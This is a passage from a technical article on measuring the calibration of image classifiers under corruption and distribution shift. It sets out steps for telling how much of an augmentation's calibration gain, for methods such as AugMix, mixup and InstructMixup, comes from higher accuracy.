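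That study also found that, for single models, the most effective way to improve calibration under shift was to add a small number of unrelated pictures, such as photographs of textures, to the data used for recalibration. Temperature scaling and most of the other recalibration methods tested change a model's confidence but not its accuracy, so any improvement that the textures bring to those methods cannot come from accuracy.

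A plausible reason is that a classifier is always wrong about a picture that belongs to none of its classes, so recalibrating it with such pictures lowers its excessive confidence on unfamiliar inputs. The study doesn't show whether the same approach works on corrupted images, because none of its shifts is synthetic.

The last study, *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), is older and covers many more vision-language models. It compared 35 of them with networks trained on ImageNet, some of which had also been pretrained on larger collections. The test sets contain sketches, renditions and newly collected photographs, but no synthetic corruption.

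Before temperature scaling, the vision-language models were not consistently better calibrated than the ImageNet networks, some of which had lower ECE. Scaling left accuracy unchanged but lowered the vision-language models' average ECE to 0.05 and raised that of the ImageNet networks to 0.15. The simple model of recalibration predicts such a rise for networks that are underconfident on clean images and overconfident under shift.

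Tu and colleagues also compared each vision-language model's mean confidence with its accuracy. On sketches and renditions, with temperatures fitted on other datasets, the two had a correlation above 0.90 across models, so less accurate models tended to be less confident. Under the arithmetical reading, every model would have kept the same confidence whatever its accuracy, and there would have been no such correlation. But this comparison across models does not show that one model's confidence falls by the right amount when its images get worse.

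## How to separate the two effects when testing an augmentation

The seven steps below help show how much of an augmentation's calibration gain comes from higher accuracy. They use at least two networks, one trained with the augmentation and one without, and a set of clean and corrupted test images. Steps 1, 2, 3 and 6 need only the two networks' outputs on those images. Steps 4, 5 and 7 usually require training more networks.

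### Step 1: Report accuracy, mean confidence and the signed gap

An augmentation changes the signed confidence gap on any test set according to

$$\Delta\,\text{gap} = \Delta\,\text{mean confidence} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy}.$$

Suppose an augmentation raises accuracy on corrupted images from 70% to 85% and mean confidence from 90% to 92%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 7. Higher accuracy alone would have removed 15 points, but higher confidence added 2 back. Reporting only ECE would at best show the net fall of 13 points.

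If an augmentation changes mean confidence at all, the arithmetical reading is ruled out for that augmentation. The direction of the change is hard to guess from the type of method. Mixup usually makes networks less confident, but *AGVBench* (2026), a comparison of augmentations for recognising people by their veins, found that all the mixup-based methods were worse calibrated than a plain classifier and that many were overconfident.

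When the gap between average confidence and accuracy is computed over all images, overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this weakness for a related measure. For example, a network that is 90% confident on noisy images and 60% confident on blurred ones, and 75% accurate on each, has an overall gap of zero but an ECE of 0.15. Researchers should therefore report the gap separately for each corruption, along with the ECE.

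Publishing the model's outputs would let readers check these results. A reporting checklist in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) includes the binning used for ECE and either a confusion matrix or a file of predictions. Only the prediction file is useful for calibration, because a confusion matrix counts how often the model predicts each class for each true class and contains no confidences.

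The checklist also includes a 95% interval and the unit resampled to compute it. That unit should be the original picture, because the 75 standard sets in CIFAR-10-C are all corrupted copies of the same 10,000 pictures. Treating them as 750,000 independent images would make the interval too narrow. This interval does not cover variation between training runs, which takes several random seeds to measure.

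### Step 2: Plot the results at every severity, clean images included

Plotting each network's accuracy and mean confidence against corruption severity shows whether confidence changes as corruption worsens. If an augmentation lowers confidence by the same amount at every severity, its confidence curve runs parallel to the baseline's. Averaging over severities would hide this pattern.

A useful summary is the fall in mean confidence divided by the fall in accuracy, from clean images to corrupted ones. The ratio is 0 if confidence doesn't change and 1 if it falls as much as accuracy. It is at least 0.79 for the AugMix network that Qin and colleagues trained on ImageNet. A network with a ratio of 1 can still be poorly calibrated, for example if it is overconfident by 10 points on clean images and at every severity.

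Roschewitz and colleagues note that researchers long tested new calibration methods mainly on images from the same source as the data used to fit the methods. Testing only on corrupted images is no better, because it misses any harm a method does on clean ones.

Averages over corruption types can mislead too. Suppose two networks always report 80% confidence. The first is right on 70% of noisy images and 70% of blurred ones, and the second is right on 90% and 50%. Both have the same mean accuracy and mean confidence, and so the same mean signed gap, but the ECE averaged over the two corruptions is 0.10 for the first and 0.20 for the second. Pooling the noisy and blurred images before computing ECE would hide this difference, because each network would then be 80% confident and 70% right.

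Results on synthetic corruptions are also a poor guide to results under natural shifts. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that AugMix does well on synthetic corruptions but poorly on WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts, such as tissue images from different hospitals.

### Step 3: Repeat the comparison after temperature scaling

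Researchers fit one temperature per network on clean held-out images and apply it unchanged at every severity. If the augmentation's calibration advantage disappears, it came from a better overall level of confidence, which temperature scaling can provide without retraining. Minderer and colleagues saw this happen with label smoothing. Any remaining advantage comes from higher accuracy or from confidence that responds better to the images.

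Results before and after scaling should appear side by side, because scaling can raise ECE at high severities, as Hekler and colleagues found for EVA. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020) note in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* that scaling also pushes accurate predictions into low-confidence regions.

Fitting a separate temperature to the corrupted images at each severity shows whether one temperature can correct the network's overall level of confidence. It can if the best temperature is about the same at every severity, but not if it rises steeply. These temperatures should be left out of the main comparison, because a user would not have labelled images with the right corruption in advance.

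### Step 4: Compare networks of equal accuracy

The AugMix experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues include a matched-accuracy comparison on clean images. Six of the seven training methods had a mean clean error between 4.9% and 5.4%, but their RMS calibration errors ranged from 3.6% to 13.9%.

AugMix improved calibration on clean images with almost no gain in accuracy. Mean error fell from 5.4% with standard training to 5.1% with AugMix, while RMS calibration error fell from 5.7% to 3.6%.

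| Network | Clean error, standard → AugMix | RMS calibration error, standard → AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 6.1% → 6.5% | 5.4% → 2.2% |
| DenseNet | 5.8% → 4.9% | 7.5% → 5.0% |
| Wide ResNet | 5.2% → 4.9% | 6.8% → 4.2% |
| ResNeXt | 4.3% → 4.2% | 3.0% → 3.0% |

On clean images, AugMix improved the All Convolutional Network's calibration by 3.2 points although accuracy fell slightly, so in that network the calibration gain was not a by-product of higher accuracy. The same comparison can't be made on corrupted images, because AugMix was far more accurate than standard training there.

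The researcher needs an ordinary network that matches the augmented one's accuracy on corrupted images, such as the larger single model that Abe and colleagues used to test ensembles. This baseline can mislead because whatever makes it more accurate may also change its calibration. Minderer and colleagues found that longer pretraining raised one BiT network's ECE by 0.9 points, so an augmentation would look 0.9 points better against that network than against an equally accurate one with the original ECE. Testing against two kinds of baseline, such as a larger network and a longer-trained one, would show how much the result depends on this choice.

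The accuracies also have to match closely, because a 1.5-point difference in accuracy between two overconfident networks can produce most of a 2-point difference in their ECE.

### Step 5: Regress calibration error on classification error

With many networks, exact matches are unnecessary. The residual method of Minderer and colleagues also works for the seven training methods that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, here with their mean results on CIFAR-10-C. The fit is the author's own arithmetic and does not appear in the paper:

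$$\text{predicted RMS calibration error} = -2.55 + 0.74 \times \text{classification error}$$

Across the seven methods, classification error and calibration error (both in percent) have a correlation of 0.80, so classification error accounts for 64% of the variation in calibration error.

| Method | Predicted RMS error, corrupted | Actual RMS error, corrupted | Residual | Actual RMS error, clean |
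|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.9 | 23.0 | +4.1 | 5.7 |
| Cutout | 19.8 | 22.5 | +2.7 | 4.7 |
| Mixup | 14.8 | 11.4 | −3.4 | 13.9 |
| CutMix | 19.9 | 19.6 | −0.3 | 4.2 |
| AutoAugment | 16.7 | 17.4 | +0.7 | 4.6 |
| Adversarial training | 17.6 | 11.9 | −5.7 | 11.0 |
| AugMix | 6.7 | 8.5 | +1.8 | 3.6 |

AugMix has the lowest calibration error but lies 1.8 points above the line, so it is slightly worse calibrated than its accuracy predicts. Mixup lies 3.4 points below the line and adversarial training 5.7. Fitting a separate line for each of the four networks keeps each method on the same side, with AugMix 1.3 to 2.9 points above, mixup 2.1 to 5.4 below and adversarial training 4.4 to 7.4 below.

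AugMix has a positive residual, but standard training lies even further above the line, so accuracy doesn't explain the whole AugMix gain. Based on the line, higher accuracy accounts for 12.2 of the 14.5 points by which AugMix lowered calibration error, leaving 2.3 unexplained. For adversarial training, accuracy accounts for only 1.3 of 11.1 points.

The two apparent winners, mixup and adversarial training, are also the worst calibrated on clean images. Mixup lowers confidence on all images, which offsets overconfidence on corrupted images but makes the network underconfident on clean ones. Adversarial training probably lowers confidence similarly, although the RMS error doesn't show whether its networks were overconfident or underconfident on clean images. A regression on corrupted images alone therefore makes methods that lower confidence everywhere look better. Running it on clean images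 too, and again after temperature scaling, would reveal this effect.

Seven data points are too few to settle much. The 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.10 to 1.38, and the typical distance from the line is 3.8 percentage points, twice AugMix's residual. AugMix also largely determines the line it is being compared with, because its classification error is 12.5%, while the other six range from 23.5% to 30.3%. Without AugMix, the slope doubles to 1.51, and the line predicts an impossible calibration error of −5.4% for AugMix.

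Fitting the line to ordinary networks alone would avoid this, but on CIFAR-10-C few of them are likely to be as accurate as one trained with AugMix. Including ordinary networks tested at milder severities would cover the higher accuracies, but it would mean comparing networks on different images.

### Step 6: Split a proper score

Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a proper score alongside accuracy and calibration error, with a plot of how many predictions fall at each confidence level, to expose calibration gains that come from discarding information. They also advise checking whether better calibration in one part of the confidence range has made the predictions less informative.

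A lower Brier score alone does not show better calibration, because the score combines squared calibration error with refinement. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a lower Brier score on ImageNet-C, along with a lower RMS calibration error, as evidence that AugMix's predictions are better calibrated. They give the decomposition in an appendix but report no refinement values.

Refinement mixes two things as well. With $\bar a$ for overall accuracy, it splits further:

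$$\text{refinement} = \bar a(1-\bar a) - \underbrace{\sum_m w_m (a_m - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

The first term depends only on accuracy. The second, called resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between bins, and so how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the example of 100 photographs, the accuracy term is 0.2176 and refinement is 0.2170, so resolution is only 0.0006 and confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

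In a rough calculation from the CIFAR-10-C averages, AugMix lowered the squared calibration error from about 0.053 to 0.007 and the accuracy term of the Brier score from about 0.206 to 0.109. Leaving aside any change in resolution, accuracy therefore accounts for about twice as much of the improvement in the Brier score as calibration does. Higher resolution would mean that confidence had become more informative, which a lower calibration error alone doesn't show.

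Resolution can be misleading because it depends on the bins and on the mixture of images. Pooling clean and badly corrupted images raises resolution if the network is less confident on the corrupted ones, even if its confidence doesn't help identify which corrupted images it misclassifies. Researchers should compute resolution separately for each corruption and severity.

For probabilities, *Performance metrics in machine learning* also lists the calibration slope and intercept, which come from a logistic regression of right and wrong answers on the log-odds of the model's confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means confidence varies too much relative to accuracy, and the intercept captures the remaining shift. A low slope can occur at any accuracy. Like temperature scaling, this method finds only simple distortions.

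### Step 7: Vary the images, the labels and the loss separately

Augmentations often change several things at once. For example, AugMix alters the training images and adds a consistency loss, while mixup alters both images and labels. Researchers can find which component affects calibration by training networks with and without each one and measuring accuracy, confidence and ECE for every version.

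Changing one component at a time can still mislead, because the effect of one may depend on another. On CIFAR-100-C, the AugMix consistency loss lowered classification error by 2.8 points when each image went through one random chain of operations and by 3.9 points when AugMix mixed several chains. Adding mixup to AugMix raised error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%, although mixup alone improved on standard training. Testing every combination of changes to the images, labels and loss avoids this problem but requires training eight versions of each network, each with several seeds.

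*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* isolated the effect of the training objective by changing it while keeping each mixing method the same. Calibration also improved on a second network, a Wide ResNet, where ECE fell in all six comparisons and accuracy changed by at most 0.99 points. The same study found that stronger mixing could make calibration much worse, but accuracy on corrupted images did not rise or fall steadily with mixing strength.

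Even a loss designed for calibration doesn't necessarily leave accuracy alone. Krishnan and Tickoo proposed one that rewards a network for being certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. It sorts predictions into four groups and maximises

$$\text{AvU} = \frac{n_{\text{right, certain}} + n_{\text{wrong, uncertain}}}{n_{\text{all}}}.$$

If 60 of 100 predictions are right and certain, 15 right and uncertain, 15 wrong and certain, and 10 wrong and uncertain, AvU is 0.70. During training, the method replaces these counts with smooth approximations. A prediction counts as certain if its uncertainty is at or below a threshold that the method learns early in training.

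If a network is certain about every prediction, its accuracy versus uncertainty (AvU) score equals its accuracy. The network can therefore raise AvU either by correcting its mistakes or by becoming uncertain about them. Adding an AvU loss to an augmentation is a useful test only if accuracy on the corrupted images stays the same.

### Accuracy is itself an effect of the augmentation

Comparing networks with and without an augmentation measures its total effect on calibration. The by-product claim, read causally, is about how much of that effect passes through accuracy. Steps 4 and 5 hold accuracy fixed to estimate this. But the augmentation changes accuracy, unlike the choice of test images, so holding accuracy fixed can create differences that the augmentation did not cause.

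In this invented example, the augmentation adds 10 points of accuracy to each network and leaves ECE unchanged:

| Network | Augmentation | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | 65% | 24% |
| Weak | Yes | 75% | 24% |
| Strong | No | 75% | 16% |
| Strong | Yes | 85% | 16% |

Two of these networks are 75% accurate, the weak one with augmentation and the strong one without. The augmented network's ECE is 8 points higher, entirely because the network is weaker. Matching on accuracy would therefore wrongly suggest here that the augmentation harms calibration.

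Comparing networks of the same strength solves the problem here. But in practice, the cause may be unmeasured, such as noise in a network's scores, which can worsen both accuracy and calibration.

Adjusting for accuracy isolates the augmentation's direct effect on calibration only under strong assumptions. No unmeasured factor can influence both accuracy and calibration, and the augmentation must not change any other factor that influences both. An augmentation that teaches better visual features could break the second assumption. The analysis must also correctly model the relation between accuracy and calibration, including any difference in that relation between augmented and ordinary networks.

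Researchers can change a network's confidence without changing its accuracy by adjusting the temperature, but no comparable operation raises accuracy without changing anything else about the network. A larger network, longer training and more data all change confidence too. A direct effect estimated by adjusting for accuracy therefore depends on these assumptions. The equation in step 1 needs none of them, but it describes only how the gap changed, not why.

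### What a benchmark with accuracy controls predicts

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, used a regression with controls on CIFAR-10-C. They trained thousands of small convolutional networks of three designs on CIFAR-10, varying settings such as the learning rate and weight decay. They tested whether quantities measured before any corrupted images were available could predict how well the networks performed under corruption.

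One of these quantities was ECE on CIFAR-10 training images, and the outcome was the difference between accuracy on those images and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The study therefore tests whether ECE on the training images predicts the loss of accuracy under corruption. It does not test the by-product claim, which concerns whether accuracy predicts calibration on corrupted images.

Nakai and colleagues ranked the networks within groups of the same design. From both the ECE ranks and the outcome ranks, they removed the part predictable from the networks' loss and classification error on the training images. They then checked whether the leftover ranks agreed among networks that differed in only one setting.

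Their score, an average Kendall rank correlation across 12,887 training runs, was 0.101 without the controls and 0.106 with them. If no ranks are tied, 0.106 means that the two sets of residuals order a pair of networks the same way about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the agreement came from one design, Network in Network, which scored 0.260, while the other two scored 0.058 and 0.052.

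ECE adjusted for the controls was also unreliable for choosing a network. Nakai and colleagues measured how far each choice fell short of the best available network, on a scale from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. The average shortfall was 0.206 when choosing by raw ECE, 0.307 by adjusted ECE and 0.394 at random. But these figures cover only networks with a very low training loss, a limit the researchers had not set in advance. Without that limit, adjusted ECE did better than raw ECE by 0.162.

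Nakai and colleagues state that the analysis is not causal, because the controls can remove useful shared signal as well as confounding. The best network in their test, the one with the smallest gap between accuracy on training images and on corrupted ones, is also not necessarily the most accurate. A network that is right on 70% of training images and 65% of corrupted ones has a smaller gap than one that is right on 99% and 80%.

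The design could be adapted to test an augmentation by comparing ECE at each severity between networks trained with and without it, controlling for classification error on the same corrupted images. Using ranks would make the result less sensitive to an outlier like AugMix than a straight-line fit would, but it would not show by how many points the augmentation improved ECE.

### InstructMixup and current reporting

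*InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tests an augmentation that edits the most eye-catching parts of a picture with a generative model, blends in a fractal texture and puts the result back into the same picture, leaving the label unchanged. The paper reports that an 18-layer ResNet trained this way had an ECE of 2.8% on clean CIFAR-100 images, the lowest of the methods compared, and an accuracy of 82.9%, against 78.0% with ordinary training.

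These results do not separate the two effects. The paper reports neither mean confidence nor results after temperature scaling. Its reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence in each bin, shows accuracy close to confidence, but only for clean images. The ECE values for the competing methods come from the paper on AdAutoMix, an earlier augmentation. Islam and colleagues followed that paper's training procedure, but differences between the experiments could still affect the ECE comparison.

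For corrupted images, the paper reports only error rates, so we can't tell whether calibration improved or confidence changed. Error fell from 29.1% to 23.6% on ImageNet images with Gaussian noise, and from 41.7% to 37.7% on images with randomly replaced content.

Islam and colleagues attribute InstructMixup's low ECE to its unchanged labels, which they say avoid the overconfidence caused by mixing labels between images. Wen and colleagues, however, found that mixup made their networks underconfident. The explanation is also hard to test because the most accurate version of InstructMixup randomly chooses, for each training image, between its own edits and mixup, CutMix or ResizeMix, which normally mix labels. The paper compares combinations of these methods only by accuracy. Reporting ECE and mean confidence for the same combinations, on both CIFAR-100 and its corrupted version, would test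 the explanation directly.
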